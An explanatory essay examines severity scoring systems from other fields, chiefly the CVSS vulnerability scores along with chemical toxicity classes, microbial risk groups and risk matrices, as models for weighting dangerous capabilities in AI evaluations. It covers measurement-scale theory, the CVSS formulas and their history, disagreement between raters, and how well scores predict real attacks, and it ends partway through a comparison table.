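# Severity Scoring Systems from Other Fields as Precedents for Weighting AI Capabilities

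## What a severity score does and why AI evaluators want one

A severity scoring system is a set of rules for turning observations about a hazard into a number or class that represents how bad it is or could be. Security engineers use such systems for software flaws, toxicologists for chemicals, and microbiologists for microbes. Regulators and managers then attach rules to the result, such as a deadline for repairing a flaw or a warning on a label. Some people who test artificial intelligence now want a similar number because the usual measure of an AI model's abilities, the share of test tasks it passes, does not account for danger.

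Suppose an evaluator gives two models the same hundred tasks and each passes fifty. Model A passes the fifty harmless ones, such as summarising a contract. Model B passes the fifty dangerous ones, such as breaking into a server. Both score 50%. The obvious repair is to let some tasks count for more than others:

D = Σ wᵢ × sᵢ

Here sᵢ is the model's success rate on task i, from 0 to 1, wᵢ is the danger weight of that task, and D is the weighted total. If a harmless task weighs 1 and a dangerous one 10, Model A gets 50 and Model B gets 500. If a dangerous task weighs 100 instead, Model B gets 5,000. Testing measures sᵢ but not wᵢ, and the hard question is where to get defensible weights.

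Totals of this kind already exist. *SecCodeBench-V2 Technical Report* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes 98 coding tasks built from real flaws in the software of the Chinese company Alibaba. The tasks test whether a model writes safe code, so a high total is good, but the arithmetic is the same. A model attempts each task ten times, and its share of successes is sᵢ. Engineers sorted the flaws into 34 Critical, 49 High and 15 Medium, following the guidelines of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. The weights are 4 for Critical, 2 for High and 1 for Medium. Critical tasks make up about a third of the set but account for 55% of the score. Chen and colleagues give no derivation for the weights.

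### Hazard and risk

Drain cleaner can burn skin and throat. That capacity is its hazard, and it stays the same wherever the bottle is kept. Exposure is how much contact people have with the drain cleaner, which is almost none if the bottle is in a locked cupboard and much more if it is under the sink in a house with a toddler. Severity is how bad the harm is, from a reddened hand to a ruined throat. Risk combines the chance of harm with its severity, so moving the bottle changes the risk but not the hazard. Some severity scores rate only the hazard, while others also include part of the exposure, and a score is hard to interpret without knowing which it does.

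An older definition treats risk as the answer to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the outcome would be. *The Trouble With Risk Matrices* (Wall, 2011) adds a fourth question, how the person deciding feels about those outcomes. Anyone who sets danger weights has to answer it, because no measurement can determine how many emptied bank accounts are as bad as one death.

A test of what an AI model can do falls on the hazard side of this division. In *Risk Tiers*, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) observe that most AI risk management relies on such tests, partly because they are fairly simple to run. They argue that developers should also estimate how much harm to expect, which requires facts about the likely users and their surroundings as well as the model. The gap between what a test shows and the harm to expect can be large. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation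 for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno compares two results. Non-experts with a leading AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. But a laboratory trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, found no significant effect of AI on completing the several stages of the work. A weight based only on the written protocols would have been too high for those participants using those models, though it might be about right for a trained team that already has a laboratory.

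### What the numbers on a scale allow

What a weight of 4 means depends on the kind of scale it comes from. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) classifies scales by how their numbers can be changed without losing information. An ordinal scale, such as mineral hardness, gives only order, so replacing 1, 2, 3 with 1, 2, 50 loses nothing. A ratio scale, such as length, has a true zero, and the only permitted change is to multiply every value by the same constant, as in converting inches to feet. "Ten times as much" therefore has a meaning on a ratio scale. Stevens's criterion for using a statistic is that its result should still hold after the permitted changes.

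Sums of ordinal ratings fail that criterion. Suppose one model passes only the 34 Critical tasks among the 98 coding tasks, and another passes only the other 64. With weights of 4, 2 and 1 for the three severity bands, the first model scores 136 and the second 113. Changing the weights to 3, 2 and 1 keeps the bands in the same order, but the first model's score falls to 102 while the second's stays at 113. The models' ranking reverses without any new information about the models or the flaws.

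Averages have the same weakness. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI researchers had people rate answers from 0 (unsafe) to 3 (safe) and reported averages, including 2.46 for the model o3. A model could get that average by giving only safe or borderline safe answers, or by giving fully safe answers 82% of the time and unsafe ones the other 18%. Relabelling doesn't change which item is the median, but the median is a poor guide to danger because a model with one catastrophic skill and nine harmless ones has a harmless median.

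Multiplying severity levels by another score makes the problem worse. *SciHazard* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) grades 2,400 hazardous science questions from level 1 to level 5, based partly on the World Health Organization's risk groups for microbes. If a model does not refuse, its score is the question's level multiplied by a factor between ¼ and 1 for how usable and novel the answer is. The lowest-rated answer to a level 5 question therefore scores 1.25, while the highest-rated answer to a level 2 question scores 2. If level 1 counted as 1 and each level were ten times as harmful as the one below, the same two answers would score 2,500 and 10.

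People have long disagreed about how strictly to apply Stevens's classification of scales. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, complain that people who apply it ignore both its early critics and later advances in data analysis. Jack Jones, who created a rival to ordinary risk scoring, takes the opposite extreme. In FAIR Institute's *Jack Jones on the Problem with "Risk Scores"*, he holds that the arithmetic inside CVSS cannot give good results because its inputs are ordinal. Stevens was milder. He granted that averaging ordinal ratings often "leads to fruitful results", and said that the error depends on how unequal the steps of the scale are. This seems right, and it is a problem for danger weights. The steps between school grades may be roughly equal, but the steps between a nuisance, a death and an epidemic are far from equal.

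So the weights in D need to come from a ratio scale, or at least from a serious attempt at one. Multiplying every wᵢ by ten doesn't affect the ranking of models, but adding one to every wᵢ may change it.

### Range compression

Range compression occurs when a scoring system gives the same or nearly the same score to things that differ many times over in danger. The best-known account of it concerns the risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against severity whose cells have priorities such as low, medium or high. JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices*, a digest of a petroleum engineering paper, describes a matrix that scores a loss of $5 million to $20 million as 5 and anything above $20 million as 6. A loss of $50 billion therefore gets the same score as one of $21 million, even though losses of $19 million and $21 million get different scores.

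Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that typical risk matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases under 10%. They can also rate a smaller risk above a larger one. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, repeats Cox's example of two fuel leaks, one that loses an ounce five times an hour and another that loses ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both arguably get the top frequency rating, so the overall rating depends on severity. The ten-pound leak is rated High and the one-ounce leak Medium, even though the one-ounce leak loses more fuel, 52.5 pounds a week.

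Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains that the cause is geometric. If risk is frequency times severity, then points of equal risk lie on a falling curve. The borders of matrix cells are vertical and horizontal, so the curve cuts through cells and no choice of colours can follow it exactly. Suppose a two-by-two matrix divides both scales at 0.5, and that more frequent hazards are milder, so that frequency and severity always add up to 0.75. A hazard with frequency 0.65 and severity 0.10 rates medium, because one of its values is above 0.5, and its risk is 0.065. A hazard with frequency 0.40 and severity 0.35 rates low, but its risk is 0.14. Every medium hazard on that line has a lower risk than every low one, so ranking them at random would be more accurate. Cox calls such ratings "worse than useless". These cases are not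 unusual, since many real hazards are either common and mild or rare and severe.

Part of the damage comes from the labels. The United Kingdom's National Risk Register has used likelihood classes in which each step is five times as likely as the last, but the labels rise by only one. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments, with 2,699 people in total, which found that labels of 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 helped readers compare risks. This improvement is easy to make when somebody knows the size of the steps, but for many AI dangers nobody does. Caputo and colleagues accept that some numerical estimates would have unacceptably wide error bars.

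### Four systems and five steps

Four established systems offer material for danger weights.

CVSS scores one software flaw at a time. A rater answers set questions, such as whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, and a formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10. Each score falls into a band, the highest of which is Critical, and many organisations set repair deadlines by band.

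The Globally Harmonized System (GHS) is the United Nations scheme for classifying and labelling chemicals. It classifies acute poisons largely by their LD50, the dose per kilogram of body weight that kills half of a group of test animals. The LD50 is a ratio quantity, and the GHS divides it into five categories, with Category 1 the most toxic.

Microbiologists sort microbes into four risk groups by how serious a disease each causes, how easily it spreads and whether a treatment or vaccine exists. A microbe's risk group is different from a biosafety level, which is a set of laboratory precautions also numbered from 1 to 4.

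Technology readiness levels (TRLs) rate how mature a technology is, from 1 (a basic principle) to 9 (proven use). They do not measure danger, but they are relevant to it because a harmful technique that works only on paper is a more distant threat than one that works in the field.

The four systems share five steps, which resemble the phases Krisper finds in risk matrices. Someone chooses the unit to score, rates or measures it, combines the ratings, divides the results into bands and attaches duties to each band. Judgment enters at different points. Toxicologists measure, and they have little to combine for a single chemical. CVSS raters choose between worded options and a formula combines their choices, whereas the experts who assign risk groups combine their ratings in their heads. For AI, even the unit is not settled. Chen and colleagues score single tasks, while AI developers assign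 danger levels to whole models.

### Three tests of a scoring system

Li and colleagues had three experts rate answers to 173 high-risk science questions and measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.568 for a single overall harm rating, compared with 0.811 for a rating of how usable an answer was and 0.768 for a rating of how much new risk it added, which supports asking narrow questions. But close agreement doesn't guarantee that a scale works as intended. According to *Rating the Raters* (2026), AI raters can agree closely on items whose numbered options do not line up in their intended order. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) tested 33 set-ups in which an AI model judged answers to work tasks. All of them ordered the answers better than chance, but their scores differed systematically from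 human workers' scores. An evaluator who let such a judge set danger weights might get a usable ranking but the wrong ratios between weights.

An outcome test compares scores with the harm that later occurred, and for a long time hardly anyone ran one on risk matrices. Cox noted in 2008 that little research had checked whether risk matrices improve decisions. Petroleum engineers later looked for published studies showing that they do and found none (JPT digest).

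When rules depend on a score, people may be tempted to choose the ratings that lower it. Krisper describes a method from the car industry in which engineers add up ratings for severity, exposure and controllability. A total of 10 puts a part in the strictest safety class, and a total of 9 puts it one class lower, which halves the development effort. The standard lets engineers rate exposure either by how often a situation arises or by how long it lasts, and the choice can change the rating. Engineers could therefore choose whichever gives the lower rating, though Krisper does not report that anyone has done so on purpose. AI developers face a similar temptation. Caputo and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that, without regulation, the companies building the most advanced models were themselves deciding how much risk was acceptable.

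## How CVSS turns ratings into a number

*Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022) traces CVSS to 2003, when the United States government's National Infrastructure Advisory Council asked security experts from industry and universities to design a common way of rating software flaws. In 2005 the project passed to the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), a non-profit association that had more than 650 member organisations when SecurityWeek reported on version 4.0. FIRST's CVSS Special Interest Group, a volunteer committee, maintains the system.

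According to FIRST (2019), the payment card industry added CVSS to its security standard in 2007, and merchants that process cards must show that none of their systems has a flaw scoring 4.0 or higher.

### The versions

Version 1.0 came out in 2005 without review by a wide range of organisations, and its users soon found faults. Reid, Mell and Scarfone (2007), in *CVSS-SIG Version 2 History*, mention scores that clustered around a few values and a shortage of high ones. Version 1.0 also took points off a flaw if attack code for it was hard to write, and kept the deduction even after someone had written the code. A flaw behind a major worm (a program that spreads from one computer to the next by itself) could therefore score lower because the worm was harder to write, although the victims suffered just as much.

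In version 2.0 (2007), raters judge only how hard an attack is once the code exists. The committee also added a middle option for complexity and an option for attackers on the same local network. While designing this version, the committee rescored old flaws whose importance had since become clear, which amounted to an informal outcome test.

Version 3.0 (2015) introduced a new equation and a rating called Scope, for damage that spreads beyond the flawed component. Version 3.1 (2019) kept the base equation and clarified the instructions. Version 4.0 (November 2023) dropped the equation. Version 3.1 is still the best to study first, because anybody can check its whole calculation by hand.

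### The version 3.1 formula

A rater answers eight questions about a flaw, and FIRST attaches a constant to each possible answer except those about Scope.

| Rating | What the rater judges | Options and constants |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector (AV) | How close the attacker must get | Network 0.85; Adjacent, meaning the same local network, 0.62; Local, such as an account on the machine, 0.55; Physical 0.2 |
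| Attack Complexity (AC) | Whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control | Low 0.77; High 0.44 |
| Privileges Required (PR) | What access the attacker must already have | None 0.85; Low, an ordinary user's, 0.62; High, an administrator's, 0.27 |
| User Interaction (UI) | Whether somebody else must act, for instance by opening a file | None 0.85; Required 0.62 |
| Scope (S) | Whether the damage crosses a security boundary, as when an attacker inside a virtual machine deletes files on the host computer | Unchanged; Changed |
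| Confidentiality (C) | How much secret information leaks | High 0.56; Low 0.22; None 0 |
| Integrity (I) | How much data the attacker can alter | High 0.56; Low 0.22; None 0 |
| Availability (A) | How far the attacker can shut the service down | High 0.56; Low 0.22; None 0 |

If Scope is Changed, the constants for Low and High privileges rise to 0.68 and 0.5. The formula first combines the three kinds of damage into an impact sub-score (ISS):

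ISS = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)

Impact = 6.42 × ISS, if Scope is Unchanged

Impact = 7.52 × (ISS − 0.029) − 3.25 × (ISS − 0.02)¹⁵, if Scope is Changed

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

If Impact is zero or less, the base score is 0. Otherwise:

Base score = Roundup(Minimum(Impact + Exploitability, 10)), if Scope is Unchanged

Base score = Roundup(Minimum(1.08 × (Impact + Exploitability), 10)), if Scope is Changed

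The Roundup function rounds the result up to one decimal place. Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are Low, 4.0 to 6.9 Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 High, and 9.0 to 10.0 Critical.

One example is a flaw that anyone can attack over the internet. The attack has low complexity and requires no account and no help from a user. Its Scope is Unchanged, and the attacker gains full control, so all three kinds of damage are rated High.

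ISS = 1 − 0.44 × 0.44 × 0.44 = 0.915

Impact = 6.42 × 0.915 = 5.87

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89

The sum is 9.76, which rounds up to 9.8, a Critical score. This is a common result. In January 2021 the US National Vulnerability Database held 73,446 flaws with version 3.1 scores, and 9,979 of them had exactly these eight ratings, more than had any other combination. Changing one rating at a time has these effects:

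| Change to the flaw | Exploitability | Impact | Score | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 5.87 | 9.8 | Critical |
| A user must act | 2.84 | 5.87 | 8.8 | High |
| Complexity is High | 2.22 | 5.87 | 8.1 | High |
| The attacker needs an administrator's access | 1.23 | 5.87 | 7.2 | High |
| The attacker must touch the machine | 0.91 | 5.87 | 6.8 | Medium |
| Availability is unharmed | 3.89 | 5.18 | 9.1 | Critical |
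| Scope is Changed | 3.89 | 6.05 | 10.0 | Critical |

Each further kind of damage adds less to the score than the one before. The flaw scores 7.5 if it compromises only confidentiality, 9.1 if it also compromises integrity, and 9.8 if it compromises availability as well.

The formula adds exploitability to impact, whereas expected harm is the chance of success multiplied by the size of the harm. The difference is large for flaws that are hard to exploit. For example, an attacker might need to touch the machine, already have administrator access, wait for favourable conditions and rely on a user's mistake. Exploitability then drops to 0.12, about one thirty-second of its value in the worked example, but a flaw with full impact still scores 6.0.

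The impact ratings also leave out the number of customers, the money lost and any threat to life, which FIRST puts outside the scope of CVSS. A flaw that lets an attacker wipe a hobbyist's photo server can therefore get the same 9.8 as one that lets an attacker wipe a hospital's records.

Some odd results come from the instructions to raters rather than the equation. FIRST asks raters to count only the harm they are confident an attacker can achieve. In one of its examples, anyone on the internet can make a web server reveal the administrator's password. The rater doesn't know whether the attacker would have anywhere to use it, so only confidentiality counts and the score is 7.5. In another example, an attacker who already has an ordinary account on a machine obtains an administrator's password and can log in with it. All three kinds of damage count, so the flaw scores 7.8, although far fewer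 people could carry out the attack.

Attackers also combine flaws. In one of FIRST's examples, an attacker uses a remote flaw that does limited damage, which scores 6.3 by the formula, to reach a local flaw that gives full control, which scores 7.8. The attacker can then take full control remotely, so the pair scores 8.8. FIRST lets analysts score such chains but doesn't require it. A list of danger weights for separate AI skills would also miss the effect of combining them, since two skills may be far more dangerous together than either is alone.

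### 2,592 combinations on 101 scores

Multiplying the number of options for each metric gives 4 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 2,592 possible combinations of ratings. The scale from 0.0 to 10.0 has only 101 scores, so each score corresponds to nearly 26 combinations on average. The 96 combinations with no impact all score 0.0, and some scores may have no combinations.

Very different flaws can therefore share a score. A flaw that lets anyone on the internet crash a server, but not read or change anything on it, scores 7.5. So does one that lets an attacker take full control of the machine, but only under difficult conditions and with a user's unwitting help. Because a security team can't tell these flaws apart from the number alone, FIRST requires anyone who publishes a score to also publish the ratings behind it, in a short string of letters called a vector.

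### Where the constants came from

The constants come from fitting a curve to expert opinion. According to Mell and colleagues, the committee rated a set of real flaws on the eight questions in 2014 and 2015 and sorted them by judgement into five severity levels. It then hired mathematicians to find a formula that would put every flaw's score in the range for its level. FIRST says the firm hired was Deloitte & Touche.

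No formula matched the experts' ratings for every combination. Whenever the team adjusted a constant to correct one combination, others moved out of place, sometimes by more. The committee accepted errors of up to about half a point, so a combination that the experts consider High may score anywhere from 6.6 to 9.3. Outsiders can't repeat the fitting because the specification omits the underlying data.

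None of the constants measures anything about attackers or victims. Network is worth 0.85 and Adjacent 0.62, but this doesn't mean that a flaw open to the internet has 37% more attackers. FIRST later changed the formula because, in version 3.0, some scores for particular environments fell when a rating got worse. In one case, a score dropped from 5.6 to 5.5 when the loss of confidentiality rose from Low to High. This happened because the term with the exponent 15 grew faster than the rest of the formula near the top of the scale. FIRST lowered the exponent to 13 in the environmental formula and added a new constant, choosing its value to change as few other scores as possible.

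### The case against the formula

Spring, Hatleback and colleagues criticized CVSS in a 2018 white paper, *Towards Improving CVSS*, and again in *Time to Change the CVSS?* (2021). Their main objection, which Jack Jones shares, is that the formula does arithmetic on numbers assigned to ordinal ratings. Spring and colleagues liken this to claiming that "faster + fastest = 6". FIRST never justified the numbers, which also set the relative weight of steps in unrelated metrics, such as confidentiality and attack complexity.

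The objection matters in practice for the two flaws that share a score of 7.5. High complexity has the constant 0.44, but any other number below 0.77 would keep the options in the same order. With 0.60, the takeover flaw would score 8.1, and with 0.30 it would score 7.0, while the server crash would stay at 7.5. The order of the two flaws therefore depends on a number for which FIRST has given no independent reason.

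A second complaint is that too many organisations treat the base score as the risk that a flaw poses to them. *Towards Improving CVSS* made this argument, according to TechTarget's *CERT/CC's Art Manion says CVSS scoring needs to be replaced*. Art Manion, one of the paper's co-authors, was an insider who described himself in *Desperately Seeking Severity* (2017) as a CVSS contributor and a member of the committee.

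### Testing the formula against its makers

Mell and colleagues, with Spring as second author, gave the fullest reply in a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They concede that the arithmetic is invalid in most cases, that the process behind the formula was opaque, and that nobody can make sense of the equation by reading it. But they argue that none of this matters if people use the scores only to rank flaws, because the equation can then be treated as a black box and judged only by whether it produces the right ranking.

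To find out, the researchers asked twelve members of the committee to compare 66 combinations of ratings, which together covered 90% of the flaws in the National Vulnerability Database. A program showed each expert two combinations at a time, and the expert marked one as equal to the other, more or less severe, or much more or much less severe. The researchers told the experts to go by their own opinion and not by existing CVSS scores. Sorting all 66 took 3.5 hours on average.

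A voting procedure merged the twelve rankings into a single ranking with 16 levels, starting with the pairs on which the experts agreed most. Mell and colleagues then looked for scores that followed this ranking and were as close as possible to the real CVSS scores. Minimising the average gap brought it down to 0.13 points, and minimising the largest gap instead brought that down to 0.40 points. The two sets of scores put 65 of the 66 combinations in the same band. The exception has a CVSS score of 6.8 (Medium) but would score about 7.2 (High) under the experts' ranking.

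The equation reproduces its makers' ranking closely, at least for common flaws. Nobody has formally checked the other 2,430 combinations with some impact. The experts' ranking was also less firm than the small gaps suggest. On average, two experts disagreed about 22.5% of the pairs, and in 14.4% they put the two combinations in opposite orders. One expert repeated the exercise and gave a different answer for 27.9% of the pairs.

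The study gives little support to the spacing between CVSS scores. The search moved the scores only as far as the experts' ranking required, so most of the spacing in the result came from CVSS itself. The experts could mark a flaw as "much more severe", which set a minimum gap, but they never judged how many times worse a 9.8 is than a 4.9. Anyone who uses CVSS scores as danger weights assumes that it is exactly twice as bad.

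Checking that the equation agrees with experts does not test it against outcomes. If the committee overrated flaws that attackers can reach over a network, an equation fitted to its opinion would contain the same error and match that opinion just as closely.

### Version 4.0 replaces the equation with a ranking

Version 4.0 has eleven base ratings instead of eight. The new Attack Requirements rating takes over part of Attack Complexity. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) explains that version 3.1 lowered the score by the same amount whether an attacker had to defeat a security mechanism or just retry until the timing was right, although the first is much harder. User Interaction now distinguishes attacks that only need the victim to load a web page from those that need the victim to click through a warning. Version 4.0 also removes Scope, and raters judge the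 damage to the flawed system and to other systems separately.

Together with the threat and environmental ratings, this makes about 15 million combinations, far too many for volunteers to compare. The committee therefore grouped them by five questions. FIRST defines three levels for how easily an attacker can reach the flaw, two for how difficult the attack is, five for the damage to the flawed system given its importance to its owner, three for the damage to other systems, and three for how far attackers have got in exploiting the flaw. That gives 3 × 2 × 5 × 3 × 3 = 270 sets of combinations. By default, the flaw from the worked example is in the top level for every question except damage to other systems, where it is in the bottom level.

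Experts then compared the sets in pairs, and the committee ranked the sets with Elo, the method that rates chess players from their wins and losses. A set gains points when an expert judges it more severe than the other set in the pair. Five of the committee's more than 30 members marked where in the ranking they thought Low should end and Medium begin, and so on for the higher bands, and the committee averaged their marks. Within each band, a clustering program gave the same score to sets with similar numbers of Elo points, and the scores were compiled into a lookup table.

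Combinations within a set differ slightly, so the calculator takes a little off the set's score, M, for each combination below the top of the set:

Score = M − average of (g × d / D)

The average covers the five questions. For each question, g is the drop in score to the set one level lower, d is the number of steps the combination lies below the top of its own set, and D is the greatest number of steps possible within that set. Suppose a set scores 8.0 and the next set down on one question scores 7.0. A combination two steps down out of a possible four contributes half of that 1.0 drop, or 0.5. If the other four questions contribute nothing, the average is 0.1 and the score is 7.9. The calculator leaves out any question that has no lower set.

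This method fixes much of what was wrong with version 3. It has no unexplained constants, and FIRST has described how it made the ranking. Experts could judge every set, whereas the version 3 equation extrapolated from a small sample. The interpolation still uses some arithmetic on ordinal ratings and treats every step as the same size, but FIRST meant these adjustments to be no larger than the experts' own uncertainty.

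The scores still don't measure how much worse one flaw is than another. The gap in Elo points between two sets predicts how often an expert will call one more severe than the other. Experts would rank an epidemic above a death about as reliably as a death above a bruise, so Elo would make both gaps about the same size. Danger weights for AI skills would have the same problem if evaluators derived them only by asking which of two skills is worse.

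Version 4.0 also still compresses the possible combinations of ratings into 101 scores, because FIRST wanted the new scores to be compatible with the old bands. FIRST argues that the number of possible combinations is the wrong basis for judging this compression, since people had catalogued fewer than 200,000 flaws by April 2023 and most combinations will never occur. That is fair, but nearly 14% of real flaws shared a single combination under the old version. CERT/CC, the security centre at Carnegie Mellon University where Spring and Manion worked, has built its own model of version 4.0 from decision tables. The model gives the band but not the numerical score.

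### Ratings for threat and environment

FIRST has always offered further ratings that move the score from severity towards risk. In version 3.1, the temporal ratings multiply the base score by three factors close to 1, for the state of attack code, the state of repairs and the confidence in the reports. If no attack code exists, the factor is 0.91, and the flaw from the worked example drops from 9.8 to 9.0, which is still Critical. If there is also an official repair and the reports are vague, the score only falls to 7.8.

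The environmental ratings have more effect. They let an organisation replace any base rating with one that fits its own network, and state how much confidentiality, integrity and availability matter on the affected system. If the same flaw is on a test server that holds nothing important and that attackers can reach only from the local network, its score falls from 9.8 to 6.9, which is Medium.

Version 4.0 reduces the temporal ratings to one, Exploit Maturity, and gives it more influence, partly because people had complained that base scores were too high. It also lets an organisation record a danger to human life. Any flaw that could cause a major injury or worse to at least one person gets the same rating, so one that could break a worker's leg counts the same as one that could kill hundreds. Raters can also note whether attackers could automate an attack across many targets, but this doesn't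 affect the score.

New labels show which ratings went into a score. CVSS-B uses only the base ratings, and CVSS-BTE adds the threat and environmental ratings. FIRST says a CVSS-BTE score is much closer to risk if an organisation makes full use of the extra ratings.

Few organisations seem to do so. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD) supplies only base ratings, and it could hardly supply environmental ones, since it has no information about its readers' networks. Shortly before version 4.0 came out, the security company Rapid7 (2023) wrote that only one group of ratings had been in practical use, mainly because the optional ones take time and resources that organisations might use elsewhere. Leaving them blank in version 4.0 can make the score too high, because the calculator fills the gaps with the worst case, in which attackers are already using the flaw and losing the system would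 be catastrophic for its owner.

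## How well CVSS scores have matched attacks

Researchers have tested two assumptions behind the use of CVSS base scores. An organisation that relies on the base score assumes that another competent person would score a flaw about the same. If it also patches in order of score, it assumes that attackers favour the highest-scoring flaws.

### Agreement between raters

Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2024), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, surveyed 196 people who score flaws with CVSS. Each scored four flaws from written descriptions, using version 3.1. The researchers had first asked experienced raters which questions cause arguments, and they chose common kinds of flaw to test three of those questions.

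| Rating | Flaw | What participants chose |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | A Chrome flaw that attackers exploit through a malicious download | Network about 70%, Local 30% |
| Attack Vector | An Acrobat flaw that a malformed PDF triggers | Local about 60%, Network 40% |
| Attack Vector | A flaw that lets an attacker intercept traffic | Network about 60%, Adjacent nearly 30% |
| User Interaction | Malicious code that runs when the victim clicks a special link | Required 76% |
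| User Interaction | Malicious code stored in a web page, which runs for every visitor | Required 58% |
| Scope | Each of five flaws | Unchanged about 60%, Changed 40% |

The reasons for disagreement vary by question. A malicious PDF usually arrives by email, which suggests Network, but the flaw is in a program on the victim's own machine, which suggests Local. FIRST classifies it as Local, but its guidance on such cases is spread over several documents. For code stored in a web page, people disagree about whether visiting the page counts as user interaction, though FIRST says it does. Many participants didn't understand Scope, and one compared asking 10 people for their opinion to tossing 10 coins.

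These disagreements can move a flaw into another severity band. Suppose anyone can plant code in a web page without an account, and the code does limited damage to confidentiality and integrity. A rater who chooses Required for user interaction and Unchanged for scope gets a score of 5.4 (Medium), while one who chooses None and Changed gets 7.2 (High).

Nine months later, 59 of the participants rescored two of the same flaws, mixed with two new ones. Of these participants, 68% put at least one repeated flaw in a different severity band than before, and 51 of the 118 repeated ratings changed band. Anyone who sets danger weights by asking each expert only once would miss this kind of drift.

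Years of experience with CVSS made no difference to accuracy. Participants who consult the documentation while scoring did better, but about 30% had never read it. The survey probably exaggerates the disagreement over an average flaw, because the researchers picked questions they knew were contentious. But Holm and Afridi chose most of the flaws at random in an earlier survey, cited by Wunder and colleagues, and 38% of the ratings still differed in severity from those in the National Vulnerability Database. The changes to Scope and User Interaction in version 4.0 may have removed the two worst disagreements.

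### Scores compared with recorded attacks

Allodi and Massacci (2013), in *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I Worry?*, ran one of the most thorough outcome tests of CVSS. They compared the 49,599 flaws then in the national database with 1,277 flaws that attackers had used, according to data from the antivirus company Symantec. The scores came from version 2.0. The last column here follows from their counts:

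| CVSS score | Flaws in the database | Flaws attacked | Share attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 or higher | 7,026 | 612 | 8.7% |
| 6 to 8.9 | 20,858 | 393 | 1.9% |
| Below 6 | 21,715 | 272 | 1.3% |
| All | 49,599 | 1,277 | 2.6% |

CVSS scores give some indication of which flaws attackers use. Attackers used flaws in the top group about seven times as often as flaws in the bottom group. But more than 90% of the top group never appeared in Symantec's data, and just over half of the attacked flaws scored below 9. An organisation that patched everything scoring 6 or more would have fixed 56% of all flaws to cover 79% of the attacked ones.

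A raw comparison like this can mislead, because Symantec may not detect attacks on old or rare software. Allodi and Massacci also ran a case-control study, the design that researchers used to link smoking to lung cancer. Medical researchers start with people who have the disease, find similar people who don't, and compare how many in each group smoked. In this study, an attack corresponds to the disease and a high CVSS score corresponds to smoking. Allodi and Massacci drew random samples of flaws that were technically similar to the attacked ones, to reduce distortion from differences between the databases.

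Patching by CVSS score alone reduces the risk of attack by an estimated 3%. If an organisation also considers whether working attack code exists, the reduction can reach 60%. The best evidence of which flaws get attacked came from the black market, where criminals sold kits containing attacks on 114 different flaws. About 76% of those flaws appeared in Symantec's attack data, compared with 4% of the flaws for which researchers had published only demonstration code and 2% of the rest. The Symantec data records whether anyone attacked a flaw but not how often, and it leaves out attacks tailored to a single company.

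Howland's *CVSS: Ubiquitous and Broken* goes further and says that CVSS has "no correlation to exploited vulnerabilities in the wild". The table above doesn't support a claim that strong. CVSS scores do correlate with exploitation, but too weakly for anyone to choose patches by score alone.

Estimates of how many published flaws attackers use depend on what counts as evidence. The online guide Risk Based Prioritization's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS)* puts the share at about 5%, while more than half of all flaws rate High or Critical. The Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) started in 2021, is a stricter measure. *Ties at the Top* (Martinuz and Ceravolo, 2026) tracks about 38,500 flaws published between March and December 2025. CISA listed 132 of them, or about 0.3%, within seven months of publication.

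The figure is low partly because CISA lists a flaw only when it knows of an attack, so attackers may have exploited flaws that aren't on the list. The security company Root Evidence (2025) found 3.8% of Critical flaws on the list and concluded, without enough evidence, that attackers are not exploiting the other 96.2% at all.

### Predicting attacks

FIRST also publishes the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), a statistical model trained on records of past attacks. Every day it estimates the probability that attackers will use each flaw within the next 30 days. Sasha Romanosky, who helped create both CVSS and EPSS, says in CyberScoop's *Infosec pros* that the developers built EPSS because the flaws with the highest CVSS scores weren't always the ones attackers were using.

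Unlike a CVSS score, a probability is on a ratio scale, so a 10% chance of attack is twice as high as a 5% chance. People can also check the probabilities later, since about one in ten of the flaws given a 10% chance should be attacked.

Researchers compare such systems by two measures:

Coverage = attacked flaws that the rule selects ÷ all attacked flaws

Efficiency = attacked flaws that the rule selects ÷ all flaws that the rule selects

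A rule that selects every flaw has perfect coverage but very low efficiency. Patch Day Alert's *Everything is critical, so nothing is critical* gives figures from the Cyentia Institute and Kenna Security for a rule of patching every flaw that scores 8.8 or more. The rule selected about a quarter of all flaws and caught about half of the attacked ones. Its efficiency was roughly 5%, twice that of choosing at random. These figures imply that attackers used about 2.5% of all flaws, close to the share in Allodi and Massacci's data.

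Martinuz and Ceravolo compared CVSS and EPSS at equal workloads. They reconstructed each flaw's scores as they stood 30 days after publication, selected the top 5% of flaws under each system, and checked which flaws CISA added to its list over the next 180 days.

| Flaws published | System | Listed flaws caught | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 March to 31 December 2025 | CVSS | 5 of 40 | 12.5% | 0.26% |
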